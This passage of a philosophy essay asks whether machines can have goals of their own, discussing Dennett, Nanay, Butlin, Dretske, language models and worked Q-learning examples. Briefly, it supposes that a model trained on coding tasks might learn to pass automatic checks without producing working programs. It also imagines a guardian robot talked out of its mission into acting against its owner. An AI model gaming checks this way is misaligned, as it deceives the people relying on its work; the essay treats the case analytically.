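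Suppose someone installs the device in a drinks machine in Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, so the device accepts them too. There, Q means that a quarter-balboa has gone in, and a US quarter counts as a fake. The meaning of Q has changed without any change inside the device. Dennett agrees with Millikan that the change in meaning depends on why the device is there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the device for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance of one is correct. If the device arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, and later ones acquire a meaning only when somebody notices that the device is useful and starts using it.

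The philosopher Jerry Fodor told Dennett that such cases were irrelevant to minds, because Searle was right that artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett replies by applying the same reasoning to a person. Jones travels to a planet where the animals that look like horses belong to a different species, and sees one. He might wrongly believe that it is a horse, or rightly believe that it is one of the local animals. Fodor and Searle think there is a fact about which of these he believes, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks there may be no such fact, and that people are much more sophisticated coin-checkers.

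In a letter to Dennett about the paper, McCarthy (1986) repeated that two very different interpretations rarely fit a system equally well, and added that the exceptions depend on some symmetry. In the Panama case, the symmetry is that the two coins are physically alike. If a robot collected coins and always took them to American shops to spend, we would have good reason to say that it was seeking US money, whatever its owner thought.

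The coin-checker illustrates function more than goals, because it does not steer toward anything. Suppose a householder gives her thermostat and heater to a neighbour who grows orchids. Their function changes from keeping a person comfortable to keeping plants alive, but they still steer the room back to 20 degrees when someone opens a window. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, accepts Jonathan Bennett's complaint that a vending machine is an even worse example of a system with beliefs and goals than a thermostat, but says he chose it so that nobody would argue about how to describe it. He challenges his opponents to identify what a more complicated system has that would make its meanings original.

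### The robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett imagines that you want to see the 25th century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for about 400 years, and you can't rely on your distant descendants to care about you. You could build it into a fixed installation in a well-chosen place, but someone might later put a motorway there. Or you could put it inside a giant robot that moves out of danger and searches for energy. Dennett compares these strategies to those of plants and animals.

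You will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. It may meet other sleepers' robots, compete with them for energy and water, and have to judge when to cooperate. It will derive subsidiary goals from its ultimate goal of preserving you and its assessment of its circumstances, and some of these may take a century to achieve. Some of its projects will be mistakes. Another robot might persuade your robot to give up its mission for a different one, and your robot could then act against your purposes or destroy itself.

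According to step 3 of the projection view, ascribing a goal to an artefact only restates the designer's purpose. That cannot be true of a robot that has abandoned its sleeper, since neither the sleeper nor the builders wanted it to. But we might still say that all of the robot's goals are borrowed in a looser sense, since it has goals only because somebody wanted protection. Dennett argues that anyone who says this must say the same about people. His argument, put in terms of goals, is as follows.

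- (a) The robot exists, and has the abilities it has, because it serves the sleeper's interests.
- (b) Anything designed to serve another's interests has only borrowed goals, however sophisticated it is.
- (c) So the robot's goals are borrowed.
- (d) Natural selection designed people to serve the interests of their genes.
- (e) So, by (b), people's goals are borrowed from their genes.

Premise (d) comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who describes organisms as "survival machines" for their genes. Like the sleeper, genes cannot look for food or run from a predator, and bodies do these things for them. People can also act in ways that don't serve their genes, such as using contraception.

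Someone who accepts (b) and (d) must accept (e). In that case, the robot's goals can be borrowed and still be as real as ours. Someone who finds (e) absurd can reject (b), but then the robot's design does not show that its goals belong to somebody else. Dennett accepts (e). He says that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper, and that our intentionality is real but derived from natural selection.

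### Whether evolution has anything to lend

A third option is to reject (d). The sleeper wanted protection, but genes do not want anything, and natural selection has no foresight. If evolution has no purposes, we cannot have borrowed ours from it. Dennett raises this difficulty, asking how "the literal" could "depend on the metaphorical". He answers that natural selection can favour a design for one reason and not another, without anything representing the reason. Hearts spread because they circulate blood, not because they beat with a pleasant rhythm. In the 1993 reply, he adds that engineers differ from natural selection only in degree, since some adopt whatever solution happens to occur to them.

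That seems to understate the difference. Unlike natural selection, even a plodding engineer wants the machine to work. We could therefore limit (b) to things designed by someone with a purpose, so that it no longer covers people. But suppose engineers built one robot, and an identical one evolved on a distant planet from simpler machines that copied themselves. The two would make the same plans and react in the same way to every danger, yet under the limited premise only the evolved robot would have goals of its own. The human being synthesised by chemists is also a problem for this premise, since someone with a purpose made that person.

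Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, argues that Dennett's position rests on a misunderstanding of how natural selection works. Philosophers dispute whether selection explains why organisms have the traits they have. Elliott Sober holds that selection only eliminates organisms. Suppose a mutation gives a mother a useful trait, which her daughter inherits, while the mother's brother lacks it and dies young. The daughter has the trait because of the mutation and inheritance, and her uncle's death made no difference. If the same is true of our minds, natural selection did not give them to us. Karen Neander replies that selection can help explain traits when changes accumulate over many generations. That is plausible for something as complicated as an eye, because selection spreads each improvement, which gives later mutations more chances to add to it.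 Nanay does not settle this dispute, but points out that Dennett's position requires Sober to be wrong.

Nanay has a separate objection that would apply even if Sober is wrong. A trait can have an outside cause without being derived. A shirt may be white partly because its wearer avoided spilling coffee on it that morning, but we wouldn't call its colour derived. A corkscrew's function is derived in a stronger sense, because the fact that someone designed it to open bottles is enough to explain that function.

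For natural selection to explain our minds' functions in the same way, our minds must be things of the same type as the ancestral minds that selection acted on. Nanay argues, using hearts and limbs, that no account of "the same type" will do:

- If hearts are whatever has the function of pumping blood, the explanation is circular, because function is what it was supposed to explain.
- Shape cannot define hearts, since a malformed heart is still a heart, and a fish's heart has fewer chambers than ours.
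- Descent does not work either, because an eagle's wing descends from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian and is not a foreleg. We could count only recent ancestors, but how recent they must be depends on when selection began to favour the limb for flight, which brings function back in.

Nanay concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense that ours is not, but says this does not show that computers cannot think.

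The argument about types may prove too much, since if it worked, it would also count against the ordinary biological explanation of why hearts have the function of pumping blood. The example of the shirt is more persuasive, but it is as much a problem for step 2 as for Dennett, because if an outside cause is not enough to make our goals borrowed, it is not enough to make a machine's goals borrowed either. For the machine's goals to be borrowed, the designer's work would have to be sufficient to explain them, and it is not sufficient when another robot has talked the sleeper's robot out of its mission. It may not be sufficient for a trained network either, since nobody chose the network's weights. Nanay notes that some AI systems had acquired impressive abilities without built-in routines, which made it more promising to deny that their intentionality is derived. The philosopher Fred Dretske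 thought that a machine could acquire original intentionality by learning, but could not have any when new.

In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls being "initially dumfounded" that philosophers dismissed or ignored the suggestion that we are survival machines. He says nobody disputes the biology behind it, and blames a naive hostility to Darwin in the humanities. Some of his readers may have been hostile to Darwin, but the biology supports only (d), so a reader can accept all of it and still reject (b). Such a reader would disagree with Dennett about whether people's goals are borrowed. Because (b) is a version of step 2, they would also give up the main reason for thinking that a machine's goals must be borrowed.

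### A child who learns to love music

Ordinary life gives a better reason to reject step 2 than evolution does. Suppose parents want their daughter to value music. They take her to concerts, pay for piano lessons and praise her when she practises. At 30, she plays every evening, has turned down a better-paid job that would leave no time for it, and prefers composers her parents dislike. Her goal came from her parents, but it would be strange to say that it is still theirs and that she only carries it out, particularly if they have lost interest in music or died.

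Where a goal came from is a separate question from whose goal it is. Two parents might give their son and daughter the same piano lessons because they want both to play well. The son practises only when a parent is listening, and stops when he leaves home. The daughter keeps playing without supervision, finds another piano when hers breaks, and would resist if someone tried to stop her. Playing well has become a goal only for the daughter, because only her behaviour is now guided by that aim.

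By that standard, preserving the capsule is the robot's own goal while it remains loyal. Suppose that in 2250 it moves the capsule because a river is about to flood. The builders are dead, the sleeper is unconscious, and nobody else knows about the river. The sleeper's old wish explains why the robot exists, but only something in the robot now connects the rising water with the decision to move. A thermostat meets the standard much more weakly. If its owner goes on holiday and forgets to turn it off, it will hold an empty house at 20 degrees, which nobody wants. But it makes no plans and cannot defend the setting if someone changes the dial.

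One can object that music gives the daughter pleasure, that she can ask herself whether it deserves so much of her time, and that her life would be worse without it. The robot may have no feelings or interests, so nothing would be good or bad for it. This difference may be real, and for some purposes the most important one, but it concerns what the robot is like now, not who gave it the goal. Someone who relies on this difference has replaced step 2 with a different argument, which would apply equally to a robot that nobody designed.

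The distinction also explains when a machine, like the employee who adopts her manager's sales target, makes someone else's goal its own. In this modest sense, it does so when the goal guides its behaviour through the machine's own states, even if the person who supplied the goal no longer wants it or has stopped paying attention. An AI agent that forgets its task at the end of each session owns the goal only until then. An agent that would drop the task as soon as its user lost interest may instead have the goal of doing whatever the user currently wants.

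### Language models and inherited words

Philosophers now apply the idea of borrowed meaning to text from language models. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine what they call bibliotechnism, the view that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and photocopiers, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If so, any meaning in their output must come from the people who wrote the training text. This is easy to accept for a photocopier. If the wind blows a page about Shakespeare into a faulty machine that copies it by accident, the copy is still about Shakespeare.

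Language models, however, write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald explain how even these could inherit their meaning. A program that picked single words at random from its training text would produce meaningful words, but any sentence they formed would be a fluke, like letters the wind blew into the sand. A second program might replace the name in a sentence with another name from its data. Given a sentence about the year of Shakespeare's birth, it might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The name comes from one human text and the structure from another. Modern models do something similar on a larger scale. They combine words in ways that people can understand because their training text was understandable, and if they were trained on gibberish, they would produce gibberish.

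New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to invent a name for a historical person of its choice and give true facts about them. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The description plausibly fits Robespierre. If nobody had ever called him "Marion Starlight", the name cannot have inherited that reference from the training text.

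Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might supply the reference instead.

| Whose intentions might supply the reference | Why Lederman and Mahowald are not satisfied |
|---|---|
| People who rated the model's answers in training | Models without that training also produce apparently meaningful text |
| The model's creators | One team might build a model to chat, and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are |
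| The user who wrote the prompt | A random process could produce the same prompt by chance |
| The reader | If frogs evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and made it only on nights before rain, listeners could learn the next day's weather from it, but it would not be a word |

They think the appeal to readers is the most promising of the four, and they have some sympathy with the view that "Marion Starlight" does not really refer to anyone. But if the model has intentions, it can introduce a new name the way people do, by intending to refer to someone, and no special explanation is needed. They take this as some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, in the undemanding sense that ascribing them explains the models' behaviour well.

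Their reply about the creators is open to question. They find it odd that identical models could differ in whether their text has meaning just because two teams had different plans. But the meaning of the coin-checker's state changed when the device was put to a new use, and hardly anyone finds that odd. Someone who thinks all the meaning in a model's words is borrowed could accept that the two teams' models differ.

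Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, uses creators' intentions to explain how a machine's output can be true or false. A thermostat intends nothing, but its display can truly state that the temperature is 70.3°F because people designed it to state truths. Wheeler also imagines a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account and get automatic messages from their bank addressed to "Samuel". No employee has either man in mind, but each message is for one of them and not the other because of the general intentions behind the bank's system. Wheeler argues that a language model's sentences can likewise be true or false because its designers meant it to produce true and relevant answers, and succeeded. On this view, an identical model that came into being by accident, with no training on human writing, would not state truths.

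By contrast, *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that literal meaning requires certain intentions and that language models cannot plausibly have them, though people can still gain knowledge from the models' output. Wheeler agrees that the machine has no intentions of its own but thinks the designers' intentions are enough for literal meaning.

Even if Wheeler is right, it does not follow that a model's goals belong to its designers, because a thing can carry meaning without pursuing anything, as an encyclopedia does, and can pursue a target without using words, as a homing torpedo does. People inherit nearly all their words from earlier speakers, and we do not conclude that their wants belong to those speakers. When a coding agent writes that it will fix a failing test, every word may get its meaning from human programmers, but that does not determine whether the agent then keeps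 changing the program until the test passes.

Searle could reply that a goal is itself about something, so if all of a machine's aboutness is borrowed, its goals must be borrowed too. The computer that searches for whole numbers with *p*² = 2*q*² suggests otherwise. Suppose the programmer means to type 2 but types 4. The computer will stop almost at once, with *p* = 2 and *q* = 1, because the program it is running determines when the search ends, whatever the programmer had in mind. We supply the description of its electrical states as numbers, as we would supply the pegs or the dominoes in Haugeland's two games, but we do not decide when the machine stops.

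## Goals that come from learning and reinforcement

The programmer who set a computer looking for whole numbers typed the condition that would end the search, but nobody types such a condition into a trained network. Engineers set up a procedure that strengthens some behaviour and weakens the rest, and what the network ends up doing depends on what worked during training. Several philosophers think goals come from this kind of history in animals, and possibly in machines. If they are right, a machine could get a goal from its own past even though somebody designed it.

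### A standard that nobody set

A heart that does not pump blood has something wrong with it, although nobody designed hearts. Wright's definition of function suggests why. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood and kept animals alive long enough to have offspring, so pumping blood is their function. Noses, by contrast, support glasses only by accident, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) notes. On accounts based on natural selection, the standards for whether an organ is working properly do not derive from anyone's intentions.

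But Wright's two conditions count too many things as functions. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, recalls an example from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, in which a hose leaks gas and the leak persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak is there because it releases gas, and the gas is released as a result of the leak being there, so by Wright's conditions releasing gas is the leak's function. But if the leak stopped releasing gas, nobody would say that it was malfunctioning.

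Millikan's emphasis on copying deals with this case. Hearts are copied from earlier hearts that did better than the alternatives, whereas the leak has lasted without being copied from anything. Habits don't have offspring either, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea counts learning alongside natural selection as a source of functions. According to Butlin, Shea's reason is that both processes build complex systems that produce results reliably, by keeping what has the right effects and changing what does not. No such process shaped the leak.

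A history of selection explains how something can succeed or fail without having a designer. But a heart can succeed or fail without pursuing anything, so having a goal must require more than a history of selection.

### Dretske's bird

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) looks for the extra ingredient in what an individual has learned. As Butlin sets them out, Dretske has three conditions for an output to be an action:

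- Some internal state of the system is correlated with a feature of its surroundings.
- The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because the state is correlated with that feature.

Suppose a bird pecks at whatever it comes across. When it sees a red pellet, its visual system enters a particular state. Pecking at red pellets gets the bird food and pecking at gravel does not, so a link forms between that state and pecking. If gravel had produced the same state just as often, pecking in that state would have produced food less reliably, and the link might not have formed. Dretske concludes that the state now represents red pellets, and that something like a belief governs the bird's pecking.

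*Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig 1993) describes Dretske's account of desire, in which a basic desire for some result is a tendency to form links to whichever movements produce it. On this view, a bird wants food because food strengthens its habits.

A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with the temperature and turns on the heater, but the thermostat did not learn to respond this way. Dretske distinguishes the cause that triggers a behaviour from the cause that explains why the system is wired as it is. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, imagine visiting a friend on a warm day when the garage door opens. The heat has bent the strip in a thermostat, closing a circuit to the door's motor. This explains why the door opened when it did, but not why anyone would connect a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the friend found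 that opening the door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in warm weather.

An engineer wired the ordinary thermostat as it is because the engineer knew that its metal strip indicates temperature. A rat, by contrast, can learn to press a lever for food when a light is on. The experimenter decided when food would appear, but did not connect the rat's perception of the light to the movement of its paw. That link formed in the rat because of what happened when it pressed the lever.

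Butlin reports that Dennett (1991), in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, objected to Dretske's requirement that learning establish the link. Dennett found it unclear why evolution or a designer couldn't do so instead. A simple reply is that thermostats and plants would then count as agents. The scarlet gilia, for example, has flowers that change colour at the height of summer, so something in the plant must be correlated with the season. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying, and adds that an agent should have some independence from the information that went into its initial form. He then accepts Dretske's requirement without fully defending it.

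Dennett's objection still seems good. Many spiders build their first web without learning how, and a spider that repairs its web after a storm looks at least as purposeful as a bird that has learned to peck at red things.

Jerry Fodor had earlier criticized a version of Dretske's theory on which a state's meaning depends on what it was correlated with during a learning period. He asked when that period ends. Suppose the bird pecks at a red bead. If the learning period is over, the bird has mistaken the bead for a pellet. If it isn't, the bead is part of what the state was correlated with, so the state may mean "pellet or bead" and the bird has made no mistake. Animals keep adjusting their habits, so any end date looks arbitrary. Even with a date, Fodor argued, we would have to consider what would have happened if a bead had turned up during the learning period. The Stanford Encyclopedia of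 Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls the general difficulty the disjunction problem and finds no agreed solution to it.

Many machines stop learning on a known day, when developers stop changing their weights. Fodor's point about the missing bead still applies to these machines. If nothing in training distinguished pellets from beads, training alone cannot determine which of them the system is after.

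### Learning from consequences

Butlin argues that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, AlexNet receives an image and assigns a probability to each category. The training procedure then supplies the correct label and adjusts the weights. Eventually a pattern of internal activity accompanies pictures of pandas and leads to the answer "panda". Training preserved the link between the pattern and the answer because the pattern was correlated with pandas, so AlexNet meets all three conditions. Yet AlexNet does not seem to pursue any goal, although it performs a function, as a heart does.

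Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a program from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do. DQN receives the pixels on the screen, chooses among the moves a human player could make, and gets a reward based on the score. Nobody tells it which move was correct. Its moves also affect what appears on the screen next, whereas AlexNet's answers don't affect which picture it gets next. DQN can therefore learn to make a move that scores nothing itself but leads to a position from which it can score.

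On Butlin's account, something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

- It produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning.
- That process uses information about how outputs change later inputs, and its function is to promote a particular kind of feedback over a whole period of interaction.

All agents have goals in Butlin's sense, and nothing else does. A robot that follows a programmed route through a particular maze is not an agent, because it has learned nothing. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is generally not an agent either. Pulling one lever doesn't change the choice of machines, so the program has no use for information about how one pull affects the next.

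### A delayed reward, step by step

DQN learns by a method called Q-learning. Q(*s*, *a*) is an estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*, with later rewards counting for less. After each action, the program revises its estimate:

new Q(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [*R* + γ × Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

*R* is the reward the program has just received, *s*′ is the situation it has reached, and *a*′ is the action it currently estimates to be best there. The discount γ determines how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The learning rate α determines how far each new experience shifts the estimate.

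Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and all estimates start at 0. If the program turns left, it receives a reward of 1 and the game ends. If it turns right, it receives no reward and enters a corridor, where a second step brings a reward of 10.

The first time the program goes right, the first step brings no reward and leads to a place with an estimate of 0, so its estimate stays at 0. The second step brings a reward of 10, and its estimate rises to 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5. The next time the program goes right, the first step again brings no reward, but it now leads to a place where the best action has an estimate of 5, so its estimate rises to 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25.

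| Trips along the long route | Estimate for first step | Estimate for second step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| Many | Tends to 9 | Tends to 10 |

The estimate for turning left never exceeds 1, so after two trips to the right the program prefers to turn right, although that turn has never itself earned a reward. But the program might never make the second trip. After it has tried each direction once, its estimates are 0.5 for left and 0 for right, and if it always chose the higher estimate, it would never go right again. Programmers usually deal with this by making the program sometimes try actions that appear worse.

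Nothing in AlexNet's training resembles passing credit back from the second step to the first. The correct label arrives immediately and applies only to the picture AlexNet has just classified.

Butlin also counts systems that learn from consequences in other ways. One method, Monte Carlo control, plays many complete games and averages the total reward that followed each action, without needing to represent where the action led. Another method learns a table of what each action leads to and looks several steps ahead before choosing. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) suggests that systems that search ahead with a model of their surroundings may even act for reasons.

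A system that only plans, using a model its programmers supplied, is not an agent on this account, because it doesn't learn. This is a serious drawback of the account. A traditional chess program looks ahead using rules and a scoring system that people wrote. Suppose a second program learned exactly the same scoring system through practice. Its programmers had less influence on what it is trying to achieve, but it is hard to see why it should have a goal if the first program has none.

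### An imitator, a duplicate and a frozen system

If goals depend on history, two systems could behave identically although only one of them has a goal. Butlin considers a network that learns by AlexNet's method to reproduce another system's choices. Engineers could, for example, record the move DQN makes in every situation and train a second network to make the same moves. He says that this imitator is not an agent. The consequences of DQN's moves affected its learning, while the imitator's training only matched moves to screens. Those consequences affected the imitator only indirectly, by helping to determine which moves its training data contained.

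Most real imitators are less exact. A network trained on a limited number of recorded games may make a mistake, reach a position that the recordings did not include, and then play badly. In such cases, the difference in history affects behaviour. But the verdict is supposed to hold for a perfect imitator too, and we could predict all of its moves by assuming that it wants a high score.

The verdict is harder to defend when a trained network is copied, as happens routinely when developers put the same weights on thousands of machines. Butlin says that his claims concern particular running systems, not abstract algorithms, but presumably each copy of DQN still has a goal, because its moves result from DQN's learning. The imitator's moves also result from DQN's learning, and copying a file is no more sensitive to consequences than training an imitator is. Butlin could reply that the copy preserves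 the structure that DQN's practice built, while training the imitator builds a new one. That difference is real, but it seems a small basis for claiming that only the copy has a goal.

The best-known test of historical theories is Swampman, a replica of a living person that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Artiga (2012) describes the case as an objection to theories of mental content such as Millikan's and David Papineau's. Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on a strictly historical theory he has no beliefs or goals, even if he walks and talks like the original. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent.

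Ludwig asks us to suppose that someone has existed for only five minutes. We would still be comfortable explaining her actions by giving reasons. If she opens a window, we might say that she wanted fresh air and thought that opening it would help. We would not be asking about her distant past, and she has none. This seems right, especially if she finds the window stuck and tries the door instead.

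In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer accept that a physical duplicate would have the same abilities as the original, but think this obscures how much living creatures' abilities depend on practice. A dog may sit reliably on command, but the ability fades if its owner stops giving the command. This is a good reason to consider learning when we study dogs, but a weaker one when we study a network with fixed weights, which will respond the same way after ten years on a disk.

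History does seem to matter for whether something is working properly. If one of Swampman's heart valves leaks, nothing in his past makes it true that the valve was supposed to close, but he could still want to see a doctor. Similarly, the miscalibrated thermostat's fault depended on its maker's purpose, but its target did not.

Engineers often stop a system's learning once it performs well enough. Butlin prefers to decide whether a network is an agent by asking how each output came about. On this view, a network becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does, and remains one after learning stops. If only things able to learn were agents, a network would be an agent before training and stop being one when its weights were fixed. Butlin's view is more sensible, because a person who lost the ability to form new habits could still want to eat.

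### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

Butlin applied his account to models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which learned to predict the next word in existing text, and concluded that these base models are not agents. During training, a model's prediction has no effect on the text it receives next, so the model cannot learn to choose a word for what it would make possible later. Developers can later feed the model's words back to it to produce a long passage, but it was not trained on the effects of its own words. The LessWrong post *instrumentality makes agents agenty* similarly finds no apparent incentive for a pure predictor to develop instrumental abilities that extend beyond a single prediction.

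Some translation programs compare several complete sentences before producing one. Butlin does not think this is enough for agency, because the program doesn't choose the sentence for its effect on later inputs.

A base model resembles the imitator. The negotiators whose emails it learned from may have chosen their words for the effect they would have, but the model's training rewarded only accurate prediction.

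Reinforcement learning can change this. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further using reinforcement learning from human judgements, but does not assess it separately. In a simple version of such training, a model writes an answer, receives a score, and moves on to an unrelated question. Such a model is a borderline case because it depends on what we count as an action. If the whole answer is one action, the model is in effect choosing a slot machine, since its answer does not affect the next question. But if each word is an action, every word becomes part of the input for the next one, and the score comes only at the end. Training could then make an opening sentence more likely because of what it leads to.

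Many 2026 models go through training that fits the account much better. Developers give them tasks with many steps, such as repairing a program, in which each action changes what the model sees next. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at a repair. In ten it begins by running the tests, and eight succeed. In the other ten it begins by editing the program, and three succeed. A procedure that compares each result with the average success rate of 55% will tend to make running the tests first more likely, even though running them doesn't itself repair the program. This is closer to Monte Carlo control than to Q-learning, because each action gets credit for the final result. Butlin considers Monte Carlo control sufficient for agency.

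Butlin's 2022 verdict therefore still applies to base models but, by his own criteria, not to models with this kind of training. Their agency is still a matter of degree. On Butlin's view, agency grows as the right kind of learning explains more of a system's outputs, and these models got most of their knowledge of language and code from prediction, before reinforcement learning began. A model might therefore be clearly an agent when it repairs programs but only doubtfully one when it writes a birthday poem.

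Developers also train smaller models to reproduce the successful work of larger ones. A small model trained only this way is an imitator, so on Butlin's account it has no goals, even if it repairs the same programs by the same steps as the large one. But someone deciding whether to let either model work unsupervised would mainly want to know how it responds when a repair fails. Its training history would be useful evidence about that, since practice with failed repairs probably makes a model better at recovering from them, but the history seems less like part of what it is to have a goal.

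### What designers choose and what they leave open

Designers choose the reward, the tasks, the learning procedure and its numerical settings. These choices can have large effects. With a discount of 0.9, the program in the corridor example would eventually learn to prefer a reward of 10 to an immediate reward of 1, even if the 10 came 21 steps later. With a discount of 0.05, it would turn left, because a reward of 10 one step later would count for only 0.5.

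Designers do not directly choose the policy that a system learns. In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, Räz (2016) describes a simple program that plays a game against an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and the program is rewarded for blocking the attacker by moving the same way. At first, the program has no set response to either arrow. If the attacker shows a left arrow before moving left, the program learns to go left when it sees one. If the attacker used the arrows the other way round, the same program, with the same learning rule, would learn the opposite habit.

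Räz argues that an agent comes to own the mechanism behind its actions by learning, and that designers gradually hand control over to the system as it learns. His thin notion of agency doesn't require intentions or an understanding of reasons. Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible. According to Butlin, Dretske argued that genuine intelligence must be a product of learning, and that nothing can be both artificial and a product of learning. This almost reverses the projection view, since it implies that a machine that acquired intelligence by learning would no longer count as artificial.

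Defenders of the projection view can reply that designers still choose the goal when they choose the reward, so reinforcement learning is just an indirect way of instructing a machine. The blocking program seems to support them, because whichever way it learns to read the arrows, it ends up doing what the reward was for. But the reply works only if the goal a system acquires is the reward, or whatever its designers meant the reward to measure.

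### Why the reward need not be the goal

Researchers in reinforcement learning often begin from the reward hypothesis, which *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* states as the claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. The hypothesis is about whether a reward can express a goal, not whether a system that learns from a reward adopts it as its goal.

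The hypothesis has limits even as a claim about expressing goals. Michael Bowling and colleagues showed in 2023 that, under a particular interpretation of it, a reward of the standard kind can capture a set of preferences only if they meet five conditions. One condition, completeness, requires that for any two outcomes, either one is preferred or both are equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* questions whether we can always make such a comparison, for instance between walking on the beach and eating breakfast.

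Another condition, independence, rules out some common attitudes to risk. Suppose a woman prefers $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. She also prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Many people make this pair of choices, which economists call the Allais paradox. If getting nothing has a value of 0, her first choice implies that 0.11 times the value of $1 million is more than 0.10 times the value of $5 million, and her second implies that it is less. No values for the sums of money fit both choices, so a reward that depends only on the money she receives cannot capture what she wants.

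Even when a reward can express a goal, training might produce a different one. The training procedure uses the reward to adjust the weights, but the policy may never receive the reward. Unlike a bird, which tastes the pellet that strengthens its habit, a language model may be trained on a score that never appears in the text it reads.

Policies with different goals can also earn the same reward. Suppose the reward of 10 in the corridor is always behind a green door. A policy that heads for green doors and one that heads for the reward wherever it is would make the same moves throughout training, so the reward would not favour either. Which one develops may depend on which is easier for the network to learn. Fodor's red bead example raises the same difficulty, but about what a system's internal states mean instead of what the system pursues.

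Now suppose someone removes the reward from behind the door after the estimates have settled at 9 for the first step and 10 for the second. If the program is still learning, it keeps turning right for a while. The estimate for the second step halves on each trip, and the estimate for the first step falls more slowly:

| Trips since the reward was removed | Estimate for first step | Estimate for second step |
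|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 6.75 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2.81 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

After six trips, the program's estimate for turning right has fallen below its estimate of 1 for turning left, so it turns left. If the engineers have frozen the program, its estimates don't change and it keeps turning right.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* quotes a standard textbook's description of a reinforcement learning agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". This is a fair description while the program is learning, because the learning procedure and the policy together respond to changes in the reward, somewhat as a thermostat and heater together respond to changes in temperature. Once learning stops and the policy is frozen, it no longer responds to the reward. For example, if a policy has learned to head down a corridor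 with a reward at the end, we can predict that it will head down the corridor without knowing that the reward was ever there.

On Butlin's account, the frozen program's goal would still seem to be greater reward, because its moves became established by increasing reward. He warns that he is not trying to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal's behaviour to be goal-directed rather than habitual. So reward can be the program's goal in his sense, as the standard by which training selected its behaviour, and still be a poor guide to what the program will do next. In the same way, parents' praise may have led a daughter to practise the piano even if praise is not why she plays now.

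Some systems could acquire reward, or something very close to it, as a goal. If a model trains on thousands of different programming tasks that have only an automatic check at the end in common, it might learn to do whatever passes the check. Its designers wanted working programs, but a model with this goal might pass the check without producing one if it found a way.

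## Whether only living things have goals of their own

According to one long-standing view, a system has a goal of its own only if something is at stake for it, and nothing is at stake for any machine people have built so far. A bird that never learned to find food would starve, but DQN's score at Atari games made no difference to whether DQN went on existing. A thing's origin is irrelevant on this view, so a human being synthesised by chemists would have goals of her own, but a thermostat that came together by chance would not.

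### Kant's watch and Jonas's torpedo

Immanuel Kant compared a watch with an organism in section 65 of his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). Each wheel in a watch is there to move the others, but no wheel makes another. Unlike a watch, a tree replaces missing parts, mends itself and produces more of its kind. Its leaves grow from the tree and also keep it alive, since a tree that repeatedly loses its leaves will die. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) summarises Kant's idea as the view that each part of an organism is both a means to the others and an end that they serve. A knife gets its purpose from its maker or user, while an organism's activity seems directed toward its own growth, survival and reproduction.

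Kant was more cautious than many who cite him. He thought that we have to treat organisms as purposive to study them, but that this guides our inquiry without giving us knowledge of what organisms are like in themselves. On that point, his position was close to the observer version of the projection view.

The philosopher Hans Jonas applied a similar contrast to feedback machines in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953). He accused Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A homing torpedo connects a sensor to a rudder, much as an animal connects perception to movement. But Jonas thought that an animal also cares about the outcome because it has needs, which arise from having to keep taking in matter and energy to exist. A torpedo can remain intact in a warehouse for years without taking in either.

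### How an organism makes itself

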